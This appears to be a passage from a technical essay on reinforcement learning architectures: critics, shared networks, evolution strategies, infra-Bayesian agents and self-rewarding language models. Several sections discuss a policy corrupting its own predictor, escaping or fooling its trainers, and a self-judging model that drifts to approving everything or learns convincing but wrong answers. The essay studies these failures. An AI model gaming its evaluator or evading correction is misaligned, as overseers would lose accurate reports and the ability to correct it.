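- the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy used to calculate the drift penalty.

A model in training takes up much more memory than a frozen one. With common settings, each parameter in training needs about 16 bytes, for its value, its gradient and the records that the training algorithm keeps. A frozen parameter needs about 2. If all four models have 8 billion parameters, the approximate totals in gigabytes are:

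| Method | Policy | Critic | Reward model | Reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 128 | 128 | 16 | 16 | 288 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 128 | – | 16 | 16 | 160 |
| GRPO with an answer checker | 128 | – | – | 16 | 144 |
| GRPO with a checker and no drift penalty | 128 | – | – | – | 128 |

These totals leave out the temporary results of each calculation, which also take a lot of memory. But a run doesn't have to hold all the models in memory at once. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that when writing, scoring and training take turns on the same machines, peak memory use depends on the most demanding stage rather than the sum of all three.

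GRPO can drop the critic because the group's average score serves as the baseline. In full, a response's advantage is

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

In the earlier example, the scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If all four responses score the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

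Yang and colleagues note that this works for language models because a program can return to the same prompt any number of times. ReMax, another method without a critic, needs only one extra response, which the policy generates by always picking its most likely next token. That response's score is the baseline. ReMax used half as much memory as PPO and trained twice as fast, with similar results.

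Dropping the critic also leaves one fewer module to protect. Training can't introduce errors into the group average that replaces it, though errors in the scores still affect it.

Most developers now train language models without a critic, but researchers are trying to make critics useful again for long chains of reasoning. One difficulty is that when PPO updates a token, it usually gives later prediction errors less weight, reducing the weight by a constant factor for each token of distance. With a factor of 0.95, an error at the end of a response has only 0.6 percent of its full weight in the update for a token 100 places earlier. VC-PPO, a 2025 variant, uses different factors for the policy and the critic, and trains the critic alone before the policy starts learning. *TPPO* (2026) also trains the critic first, for 200 steps.

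Another PPO variant, AsyPPO, replaces the full-sized critic with several small ones, which cuts the system's overhead by more than 20 percent. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that critics perform poorly partly because they have to produce a value in one step, so they have theirs reason in text first. They also give it information about the current policy to keep its estimates calibrated. Their method outperformed both training with ordinary critics and training without a critic, but writing out the reasoning takes extra computing time.

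The policy and the critic can also share one network, with a separate output layer for each. Of the arrangements *Performance Foundations* compares, this is the only one that takes less total computation than separate networks. The reduction is greatest when the critic would otherwise be as large as the policy.

### Learning the same things twice

Sharing a network can also help the two parts learn. To play a video game from its images, both the policy and the critic have to recognise walls, enemies and platforms. If they use separate networks, each has to learn this on its own, while in a shared network each part can use what the other has learned.

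The drawback of sharing parameters is interference, which occurs when the two objectives push the shared parameters in different directions. Suppose the policy's update would raise one parameter by 0.2 and the critic's would lower it by 0.5. The combined update lowers it by 0.3, which makes the policy worse. Giving the critic's objective a fifth of the weight would change the result to +0.1, which would make the critic worse instead. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that neglecting the critic can destabilise all of training, since the policy depends on the critic's estimates.

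Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) designed *Phasic Policy Gradient*, or PPG, to get the benefits of sharing without as much interference. It alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the policy and the critic train as separate networks.
2. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network also learns to predict the critic's targets, through an extra output that has no other use.

The second phase teaches the policy network useful features, and a penalty keeps its behaviour close to what it was before the phase began. The loss is

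½(V_policy(s) − target)² + β × KL(old policy, new policy),

averaged over stored states. Here V_policy is the extra output and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Cobbe and colleagues tested PPG on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. In nearly every game, PPG learned from fewer steps of play than ordinary PPO. Separating the training also showed that the two parts need different numbers of passes over the data, whereas in a shared PPO network they normally get the same number. One pass through each batch was almost always enough for the policy, but the system as a whole played better with more passes over the stored data in the auxiliary phase, up to about six. Cobbe and colleagues think the extra passes helped mainly by teaching the policy network better features, and less by making the critic more accurate.

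PPG needs about twice as many parameters as a shared network. Cobbe and colleagues also built a single-network version that performed almost as well. It uses a stop-gradient to keep the critic's updates out of the shared layers during the policy phase. However, the policy's updates still change the layers that the critic relies on, so the critic has no write protection.

Sharing can also make a policy worse at new tasks. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the Procgen game Ninja. Two levels start with equivalent views, and the best move in both is to go right, but one level takes 24 steps to finish and the other 50. If reaching the goal earns 10 and γ is 0.99, the starting values are about 7.9 and 6.1. To predict these values, the critic has to recognise the level, perhaps by the colour of its background.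 A policy that shares the critic's features may come to depend on the background too, which doesn't help on a level it has never seen.

Training two separate networks works badly in these games. The policy's own updates are too noisy to train it to interpret images, and Cobbe and colleagues found that without the critic's objective, the policy network made no visible progress on many of the games. Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, instead trains the policy network to predict advantages, which depend less than values do on how much of a level remains. A second version, IDAAC, also penalises features that reveal which of two moments in an episode came first.

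The researchers trained each method on 200 levels of every game and tested it on new levels. The table gives scores as a percentage of what ordinary PPO with a shared network scored.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the levels it was trained on, while DAAC and IDAAC, which kept value predictions out of the policy network, did best on new ones. The difference between DAAC and IDAAC is much smaller than the variation between runs.

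More recent work suggests that the two networks duplicate each other less than it might seem. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what each network learned in Procgen. Compared with a shared network's features, the separate policy's features held 20 percent less information about which training level the agent was playing, and the separate critic's held 35 percent more. Separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

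Garcin and colleagues explain this with an imaginary inspector on an assembly line. To act well, the inspector only needs to know whether the current part is defective. To predict future reward, a critic also needs the number of parts left. Features that encode only the value may not be enough to decide whether to accept the current part, so the ideal features for one job can be useless for the other.

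Researchers still disagree about which arrangement to use by default. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopts DAAC because its policy must work on new tasks, but describes sharing as typical. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) uses a single language model as both policy and critic, which removes write protection. The Procgen results may transfer poorly to language models, because a language-model critic usually starts from a model that can already read and so has less to learn.

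Even separate networks influence each other. When Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an extra learning objective, the policy usually began to collect observations containing more information relevant to that objective. The critic's estimates shaped the policy's updates, and the policy's actions then determined the data both networks received next. This generally made performance worse. It shows that write protection alone can't isolate the two parts, although it doesn't in itself violate consequence-invariance, since the critic's training didn't reward it for steering the policy.

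### Telling the predictor what matters

Demski raised a problem that more computing power can't solve. No predictor can predict everything, so a learner needs to concentrate on what matters for its goals. A baker, for example, should learn a lot about how dough rises and almost nothing about the pattern that spilled flour makes on the table. Training a predictor only for accuracy doesn't favor either subject over the other. The policy's goals could determine which to study, but a strict two-level system must keep those goals from the predictor because they might corrupt it.

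Byrnes replied that a designer can allow some influence as long as outright corruption is difficult. He described three ways in which he thinks the brain does this:

- The part that pursues goals helps decide where to look, what to read and whom to talk to.
- It influences how fast the predictor learns, through a mechanism involving the chemical acetylcholine. Each update still makes predictions more accurate, but the update is tiny when accuracy would be useless and large when it would be valuable.
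- It influences which memories the brain replays, and so which ones it learns from again.

In each case, the goal-pursuing part has incomplete control because other built-in circuits also mark events as important, and it has no simple way to stop them. For example, Ned may prefer not to look at spiders, but a sudden movement will still catch his attention.

Influence over learning speed can be more dangerous than it sounds. Suppose 20 percent of a baker's loaves burn, and the predictor keeps one estimate of that chance. If the policy makes updates after burnt loaves a tenth as large as the others, the estimate settles at

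(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024.

The predictor now puts the chance of burning at 2.4 percent, even though every single update moved it towards what had really happened.

Requiring the policy to set the learning speed before the loaf comes out of the oven would prevent this kind of corruption. The policy could still make the predictor learn quickly about wheat bread and slowly about rye, but it couldn't set different speeds for burnt and good wheat loaves. If the predictor keeps a separate estimate for each kind of bread, both estimates will still settle at the right values. If it keeps only one estimate for both, that estimate will lean towards wheat, the bread that matters to the policy.

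Byrnes doesn't expect such limits to hold against a superintelligent policy. He thinks they need to work only during the dangerous transition before the system understands why it shouldn't corrupt its predictor. After that, he hopes it will want accurate beliefs because they help it achieve its goals in the real world. He compares his own beliefs to a pocket calculator, which is useful to him without sharing his goals.

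Demski broadly agreed, and added that a very capable system might find good reasons to give itself certain false beliefs, which he would accept if the system understood the risks. The plan still depends on the system coming to care about the real world and not just its reward, and neither of them showed how to ensure that.

As a further safeguard, Demski suggested giving the predictor information about what the policy is doing. Suppose a baker's loaves average 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of one point, and the policy shows the predictor only the best of every ten. Those loaves average about 6.5. A predictor that treats them as typical will overrate the baker by about 1.5 points, but one that has information about how the policy chose them can correct for the selection.

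Demski's theoretical example is a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that learns to correct any pattern of error that a limited computation could exploit. He argued that a policy relying on such a predictor couldn't reliably fool it, because the predictor would anticipate the policy's plans and allow for them. This holds only if the policy can't corrupt the hardware or the input channels. If the policy replaced the photographs of the loaves with pictures from a cookbook, a predictor that had anticipated the switch could ignore the pictures, but it would still learn nothing about the real bread.

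Existing systems contain parts of both ideas. Christiano and colleagues directed the raters' limited time towards the pairs of clips on which three reward predictors disagreed most, so the predictors' uncertainty, not the policy's goals, determined which labels to collect. This disagreement was only a rough guide to what was worth learning, and on some tasks using it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

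R2M and Shan and colleagues' critic both give an evaluator information about the current policy, which reportedly improved training in each case. Neither experiment tested a policy that was trying to mislead its evaluator. In R2M, this information consists of numbers that the policy itself computes, so a policy that learned to control those numbers could use them to mislead the evaluator.

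## Whether one learning rule could do both jobs

### Two goals in one agent

Demski also objects to the split on principle. An agent that tries to maximise utility in the world and accuracy in its beliefs has two goals, and *The Credit Assignment Problem* argues that this makes it two agents. Demski doubts that such a system could "tile", meaning choose to keep its design when rewriting itself or building a successor. A capable acting part might remove the division, which would be strange because the division allowed the system to be an agent.

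Byrnes replies in *Reward Is Not Enough* that a person can want a tool whose goals differ from their own. He would enjoy having AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess, without wanting to make it care about world peace. Even if he could edit his own brain, he wouldn't retrain his eyesight to maximise reward, because he wants to see what is really there. An agent with a single set of goals can therefore approve of a part that doesn't share them.

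The reply holds only if the part is not an arbitrarily powerful goal-seeker. AlphaZero as published only chooses chess moves, but a version that could seize computers to improve its chess would be a rival. Another reader of Demski's essay questioned whether a predictor has a goal at all. An ordinary predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to make it more accurate, rather than searching through possible beliefs for the one that will maximise its accuracy. On that description, the predictor is a tool and the system contains only one agent.

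Byrnes accepts that a divided agent can still be unstable, because its parts may try to trick or hack each other. He calls the dangerous period before a capable policy comes to endorse the other parts the "Fraught Valley". Designers could delay its start by making the other parts harder to corrupt. They could also end it sooner by teaching the system early about the ideas it needs to accept correction, and only later about itself. Nobody has tested either approach on a system capable of corrupting its own parts.

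Byrnes also gives an example in which a single reward fails even without a predictor. A bird has to learn to sing and decide how long to practise instead of foraging. Suppose its song scores 0.2 out of 1 and foraging earns a reward of 0.5. If better singing earns more reward, practice earns only 0.2, so the bird forages. If worse singing earns more, practice earns 0.8, but the bird can raise that to 0.9 by singing even worse. Rewarding improvement also fails when progress is slow. According to Byrnes, birds evolved separate reward signals for the two brain areas involved.

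These replies suggest that a split can be stable and useful, but they don't show that a learner needs one. Researchers have proposed at least four ways to do without it.

### Learning everything from reward

REINFORCE learns to act without a critic, at the price of noisy updates. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, also learn from scores alone, but they try out random changes to the parameters instead of random actions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a simple version to language models:

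1. A program makes N copies of the model and adds random noise to every parameter. Copy n has parameters θ + σεₙ, where εₙ is a list of standard normal draws and σ sets the size of the changes.
2. Each copy does the task, always choosing its most likely next token, and receives a score.
3. The program standardises the scores, as GRPO does, to get Zₙ.
4. It updates the original model by

   θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ.

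The model moves towards the copies that scored well and away from the others. Suppose a baker changes the heat and the rising time together, in steps of one unit instead of amounts drawn from a normal distribution.

| Loaf | Change in heat | Change in rising time | Mark | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 7 | +0.63 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 8 | +1.26 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1.26 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 5 | −0.63 |

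The average product of Z and the change is 0.95 for heat and 0.32 for rising time, so the rule raises both, but raises heat about three times as much. It needs no prediction and no formula connecting the oven to the family's tastes.

The method is closely related to REINFORCE. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive it from

∇J(θ) = E[f(x) × ∇ log π(x | θ)],

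where x is a complete set of parameters drawn from the distribution π, and f(x) is its score. REINFORCE uses the same formula with an action in place of x. For a language model, REINFORCE adds randomness at every token, whereas evolution strategies add it once per copy. Qiu and colleagues think this explains why their results varied less between runs.

Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per round, although researchers had generally assumed that random search over billions of parameters would be hopeless. They tested the method on Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of their seven models, with the better result from two group sizes for GRPO.

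| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The researchers tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies on every model, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour their method. However, it covers only one task, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the method as competitive with reinforcement learning across a wider range of tasks. The first version of Qiu and colleagues' paper also reports that evolution strategies usually matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth of the training evaluations, but the abstract of a later version no longer lists this advantage.

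Evolution strategies don't use backpropagation, so a model in training needs little more memory than a frozen one. The noise added to the model's weights takes up little space because the program can recreate it from a stored random seed.

Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computation needed for large populations by building each layer's noise from two thin matrices, A and B, of width r, as E = ABᵀ/√r. For a layer with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns and r = 1, this takes 8,000 random numbers instead of 16 million. Training billion-parameter models became about a hundred times faster, and the results on reasoning tasks were competitive with GRPO's.

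They also trained a language model from scratch, using populations of up to 1,048,576 altered copies. It predicted text slightly better than a different kind of model trained by backpropagation, with a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58. But in text prediction, backpropagation can compute the gradient directly, without trying out any altered copies.

This one-level learner has no protected predictor, but the program that scores the copies and the program that combines their scores are both protected, since they sit outside the network. If a copy could edit its own score, the update would move the model towards that copy.

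The rule doesn't protect a predictor inside the network either. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of objectives, the update approaches the ordinary gradient as models grow, if the noise shrinks fast enough. Applying evolution strategies to Ned's whole brain would therefore make him worse at recognising spiders, as backpropagation did.

A designer can protect the predictor's accuracy by including it in the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks a model a question and, in a separate prompt, asks the model about its own knowledge. Backpropagation can't compute a gradient across the two contexts, but evolution strategies can train the model on a single score for the pair of answers. That score can't reward only agreement between the two answers, because a model could then succeed by getting every question wrong and always saying that it didn't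 know.

Evolution strategies may make some kinds of judge exploitation less likely. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to be concise, with a reward that depended only on how close a response's length was to that of a short correct answer. When trained using GRPO with little or no drift penalty, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. It didn't do this in any of the reported runs with evolution strategies, which used no drift penalty, although the researchers ran each setting only four times.

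They suggest this is because the method maximises the average score across many similar copies of a model. Suppose an honest strategy scores 1 in every copy, while a trick scores 10 in 5 percent of copies and 0 in the rest. The trick averages 0.5, so the honest strategy wins. But if the trick works in half the copies, it averages 5 and wins. A judge that gives higher scores to dark crusts will reward molasses in nearly every copy, so averaging does not protect against that error.

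### Treating everything as prediction

A second proposal treats action as a kind of prediction. According to predictive processing, a theory of the brain, perception and movement both reduce the difference between what the brain expects and what it senses. Perception does this by changing the expectation, and movement by changing the world. On this theory, a person who strongly expects to feel their arm rising will raise it. Active inference, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends this idea to planning.

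In a very simple version, an agent has a sensor reading o, an estimate μ and a built-in expectation η. It reduces the quantity

F = ½(o − μ)² + ½(μ − η)².

Suppose a baker's oven is at 180 degrees and the baker has a built-in expectation of 220. The estimate that minimises F is 200. The sensor reading is still below this estimate, so the baker can reduce F further by turning up the heat. This continues until the oven and the estimate both reach 220, so minimising F has controlled both perception and action.

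But the baker's initial estimate was 20 degrees too high. The built-in expectation is really a preference, and it distorts the baker's beliefs, a mild form of Ned's wishful thinking. Giving the sensor term nine times as much weight only reduces the error to 4 degrees. Many versions of active inference instead list preferred outcomes separately from beliefs about the world, which brings back a division between the two.

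The designer, or evolution in the case of a brain, also has to prevent the learning rule from changing the preference, η. If the rule could change η at the same speed as the other two numbers, all three would settle at 200. F would be zero, but the bread would be underbaked.

Demski suspected that the theory has another protected layer. Planning and perception may both be forms of inference, but inference uses a model that the agent has to learn first. He thought both might work only because this learning happens in a lower layer that the agent's goals don't influence. In the baker's case, the procedure that learns how the dial affects the temperature must aim for accuracy, not for 220 degrees. Demski wasn't sure of this, and said the theory seemed to obscure his problem more than it solved it.

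Byrnes points out that expectations about one's own movements can be self-fulfilling. Whether a person expects to stand up or stay seated, the expectation comes true. He thinks the brain chooses between such expectations with a separate system that rates them as good or bad and learns by reinforcement.

Engineers have a simpler way to treat choosing an action as a prediction problem. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 design, trains on records of past behaviour. It learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the total reward that followed, called the return. To use it, a person enters the current situation and a high return, then carries out the action it predicts. Training has no gradient gap because the record always contains the action to be predicted.

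With enough data, the model learns

P(action | situation, return) ∝ P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action).

Suppose half the records show a plain recipe that always earns 6, and the other half show a risky one that earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. A user who asks for a return of 10 will always get the risky recipe, because only that recipe has ever earned 10. It will earn 1 on average. The prediction correctly identifies the recipe that goes with a return of 10, but choosing the best recipe requires the average return of each, which a critic estimates.

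The training objective here doesn't include the policy's success, so the learner's objective stays separate from it throughout. The choice of which return to request and the program that measured the recorded returns remain outside the learner. Errors in those measurements carry over to the policy, so if the highest recorded returns came from tampering, requesting a high return will produce tampering.

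### Beliefs that depend on the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, answered Demski's two-agents objection more directly. She wrote that the separation doesn't exist for one kind of agent, because the rule that updates the agent's beliefs depends on its utility function.

Kosoy starts from the premise that the real world is too complex for any agent to model completely, particularly when it contains other agents. Her agent therefore uses incomplete hypotheses. One might be that every second digit in a sequence is zero, with the other digits left open. The agent assigns no probabilities to what a hypothesis leaves open and instead prepares for the worst case.

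A fuzzy belief φ gives each possible environment μ a grade between 0 and 1, with 1 as the highest grade. The grades must also be concave, which means that a mixture of two environments gets at least the corresponding mixture of their grades. The value of a policy is

V = 1 + min over μ of (E[U] − φ(μ)),

where U is the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and E[U] is what the policy earns on average in μ. Suppose a policy earns 0.6 in an environment with a grade of 1, and 0.2 in one with a grade of 0.7. The two terms are −0.4 and −0.5, so the policy's value is 0.5. If the second grade were 0.5, its term would be −0.3 and the first environment would determine the value, 0.6. An implausible environment thus matters only if it is bad enough.

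Kosoy's early work on such beliefs ran into mathematical problems, and in 2020 she and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor replaced it with a theory called infra-Bayesianism. Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, explains the new update with a coin game. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two sets of rules applies, and has no basis for giving either a probability:

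- Under COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- Under REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails is clearly right, which leaves two policies to compare.

| Policy | Average under COPY | Average under REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
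|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side shown | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan always to say "tails". (Saying it three-quarters of the time when the coin shows heads would guarantee 0.625, but Diffractor considers only policies that don't randomise.)

Now the coin shows heads. An agent that forgets it could have landed tails sees that each answer earns 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other. The worst case is 0 for both answers, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

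The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by remembering what the agent would have earned if the coin had shown tails. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write it as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μ gives the probabilities of histories under one hypothesis, λ is a weight, L picks out the histories that fit the observation, and g gives the reward for each complete history. The number b stores the value of the histories that the observation has ruled out.

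After heads, b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, and the remaining histories have a weight of one half. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. The agent therefore says "tails", as planned. A final rescaling step doesn't change the choice.

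This update depends on both the rewards and the agent's policy. If a coin showing tails had been worth 0.5 under both sets of rules, b would be 0.25 for each, and the agent would be indifferent after seeing heads. An agent that would have said "heads" on seeing tails has b = 0 for COPY, and its best answer on seeing heads changes to "heads".

One reader objected to binding the agent so closely to its earlier plan. Suppose saying "heads" after heads earned 0.1 under REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. An agent that has seen heads could then guarantee itself 0.1 by saying "heads", while saying "tails" would guarantee it nothing, yet under the update it should still say "tails". Kosoy replied that someone could also ask why beliefs should follow Bayes' rule. She wants the agent's choices to agree with its original plan because guarantees about learning are stated relative to its starting beliefs.

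Kosoy's theory answers the claim that the agent must be two agents. Planning and updating both serve the same worst-case guarantee, so the agent doesn't need a separate objective for its beliefs. The theory also avoids wishful thinking, because the rewards affect only which set of rules counts as worse, not the chance of heads under either set. But the agent still needs write protection to keep the reward function g fixed. If its actions could replace g with a function that gives every history a 1, every policy would look perfect.

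Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In one experiment, it chose repeatedly between two slot-machine arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other paying 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also sometimes cost 1,000. The researchers gave ordinary Bayesian agents a prior probability that the world was risky, but gave the infra-Bayesian agent none.

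When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 percent, the same as a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A greedy Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1 percent had a rate of 65 percent. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median loss of 39.6 compared with the best possible policy, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

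In another test, the agent knew only that one arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change at every step. It always chose the second arm, and would have continued even if the first had paid more for a long time. This is sensible if an opponent sets the probabilities, but otherwise it gives up a lot of reward.

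The theory is most useful where others react to the policy itself. Aryal and colleagues tested an agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent can also take an open box containing 1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly above and below that threshold, but the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

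All these tests involved one-step choices and a handful of hypotheses. None of them let the agent interfere with its rewards.

### Feedback on every part

The fourth approach is complete feedback, which Demski proposed in 2024 and considers necessary but not sufficient for safety. It would let trainers correct any part of a system, including the parts that evaluate. He explains it through logical induction, in which beliefs come from a market where small programs called traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays 1 if its statement proves true, so its price serves as a probability. Traders that bet well gain influence over prices.

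In ordinary reinforcement learning, trainers can give feedback on only some of these statements. Suppose one trader bets that a loaf is good whenever the family will give it a high mark, and another bets that a loaf is good whenever it is well baked. If the market receives only marks, nothing counts against the first trader, because it treats every high mark as proof that it was right. That trader may go on to support bribing the family.

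With complete feedback, trainers can insert any trader, including one that works out another trader's bets and makes the opposite ones. In a simplified market, the price of a claim is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Suppose one trader has 60 percent of the wealth and gives "bribing the family is good" a probability of 0.9, while a second has 40 percent and gives it 0.2. The price is 0.62. If the trainers insert a trader that cancels the first one's bets, only the second trader's probability affects the price, which falls to 0.2.

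The system accepts all the feedback it has already received, but it doesn't have to trust feedback it expects in the future. Demski wants trainers to teach it which feedback is legitimate, and in particular not to trust approval it would get by manipulating people. Otherwise, a trader could support actions that lead the trainers to reward that trader. Demski treats this as a separate problem, which the trainers would have to solve by betting against such traders.

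The market uses the same rule for beliefs about facts and beliefs about what is good, so the design has only one level. The trainers' access to the market and their judgement protect it. A policy that could lock the trainers out, or fool them about what its traders were doing, would escape correction. Demski agreed with a reader that the idea needed a better explanation, with the mathematics spelled out.

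Byrnes doubts that trainers can safely correct beliefs in this way. Suppose they don't want a system to know how to make a biological weapon, so they insert a trader that bets against true statements about the subject. That trader loses money whenever the evidence contradicts it, and the other traders, who still gain from accuracy, can profit by working around it. Byrnes is more comfortable with feedback that chooses between self-fulfilling expectations, such as expecting to stand up or expecting to stay seated. Either expectation would turn out to be accurate, so the trainers wouldn't be working against the rest of the system's training.

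### Learning, efficiency and protection

The first of three easily confused claims is that a learner with a single learning rule can learn to act at all. REINFORCE and evolution strategies show this, at least for tasks the learner can repeat.

Whether a single rule can learn efficiently depends on the task. Thirty altered copies were enough to improve a language model that had already learned a great deal, and Qiu and colleagues can't yet explain why so few were needed. Training a model from scratch took far more copies. Both experiments ran every copy on the same task, so they don't answer Demski's original question about a learner that can't rerun events.

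The remaining claim is that a single rule can protect its own evaluations, which is harder, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a network's score is a × q, where q is the quality of its bread and a is how generously it scores that bread. If a = 1 and q = 5, the score rises by 5 for each unit of a and by 1 for each unit of q. A rule that follows the gradient of the score will therefore change a five times as fast as q.

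Evolution strategies would have the same problem, because they estimate the same gradient. The designer could train *a* to match the family's marks, freeze it, or move the judging to a separate program. Each remedy restores part of the division that the single rule was supposed to remove.

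## Language models that train on their own judgments

A language model that grades its own answers is a network of this kind, because the same weights determine both how good an answer is and how generously the model scores it. Developers accept the risk because the arrangement needs no second model and the judge can improve during training.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began with Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions that people had written and answered, and on 1,630 examples of judging. They kept a judging example only if its scores ranked the answers as people had. Each round of self-training then had five steps:

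1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5 against a written list of criteria. It does this three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the pair if they tie.
5. The model trains on these pairs, and the updated model starts the next round.

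The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the direct alignment algorithms. Its loss for a winning answer w and a losing answer l is

−log σ(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l))),

where π₀ is a fixed reference model, typically the one that started the round. This is the loss for training a reward model, with the change in each answer's log-probability in place of its score. The judge's scores only decide which answer wins. If the judge became one point more generous to every answer, the pairs would stay the same, and if it gave everything a 5, there would be no pairs left to learn from.

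Over two rounds of self-training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 percent. The model also became better at judging: its agreement with people about which of two answers was better rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent, although people had supplied no further examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suspect that a model that follows instructions better also follows the instructions for judging better.

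The answers more than doubled in length over the same two rounds, and language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, so the win rates may overstate the improvement. A small blind comparison, in which the researchers picked the better answers, also indicated an improvement. Performance in mathematics improved little, and accuracy on one set of grade-school problems fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own judging.

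### A judge that learns to say yes

Raising the score directly is riskier than learning from pairs. Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y, and R(y) the score it then awards. If both depend on the same parameters, the gradient of the average score has two parts:

∇ Σ π(y)R(y) = Σ R(y)∇π(y) + Σ π(y)∇R(y).

The first part makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second raises the scores of the answers the model already gives. With a separate judge, the second part is zero because the policy's parameters don't affect R.

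In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere both to answer prompts and to judge its own answers, using the judge's scores to train the same weights for both roles. Each prompt contained several requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, which another model had turned into a checklist beforehand. The score depended on how many items the judge marked as met. After 400 steps, accuracy on IFEval, a test whose requirements an ordinary program can check, had fallen from 73.9 to 55.1 percent. The researchers call this failure "always-yes collapse".

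They point to a cause besides the gradient. A model is most likely to be overconfident when judging the answers it writes most readily, so its errors as a judge are concentrated in the answers that training samples most often.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

DPO removes the direct pressure towards leniency, because the program sets the pairs before each update. The model can still learn to write wrong answers that its judge rates highly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) looked for this in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

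In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school mathematics problems. Zhou suppressed its reasoning by switching off its thinking mode and asking for only a final answer and a short trace. This kept accuracy near 20 percent and left many wrong answers to exploit. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without seeing the correct answer. It then trained with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou compared the verdicts with the official answers on 1,319 separate test problems and never used those answers in training.

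The judge's pass rate, the share of all answers it accepted, rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs. True accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. When Zhou continued for five rounds, the pass rate held at about 0.9 and accuracy stayed roughly flat.

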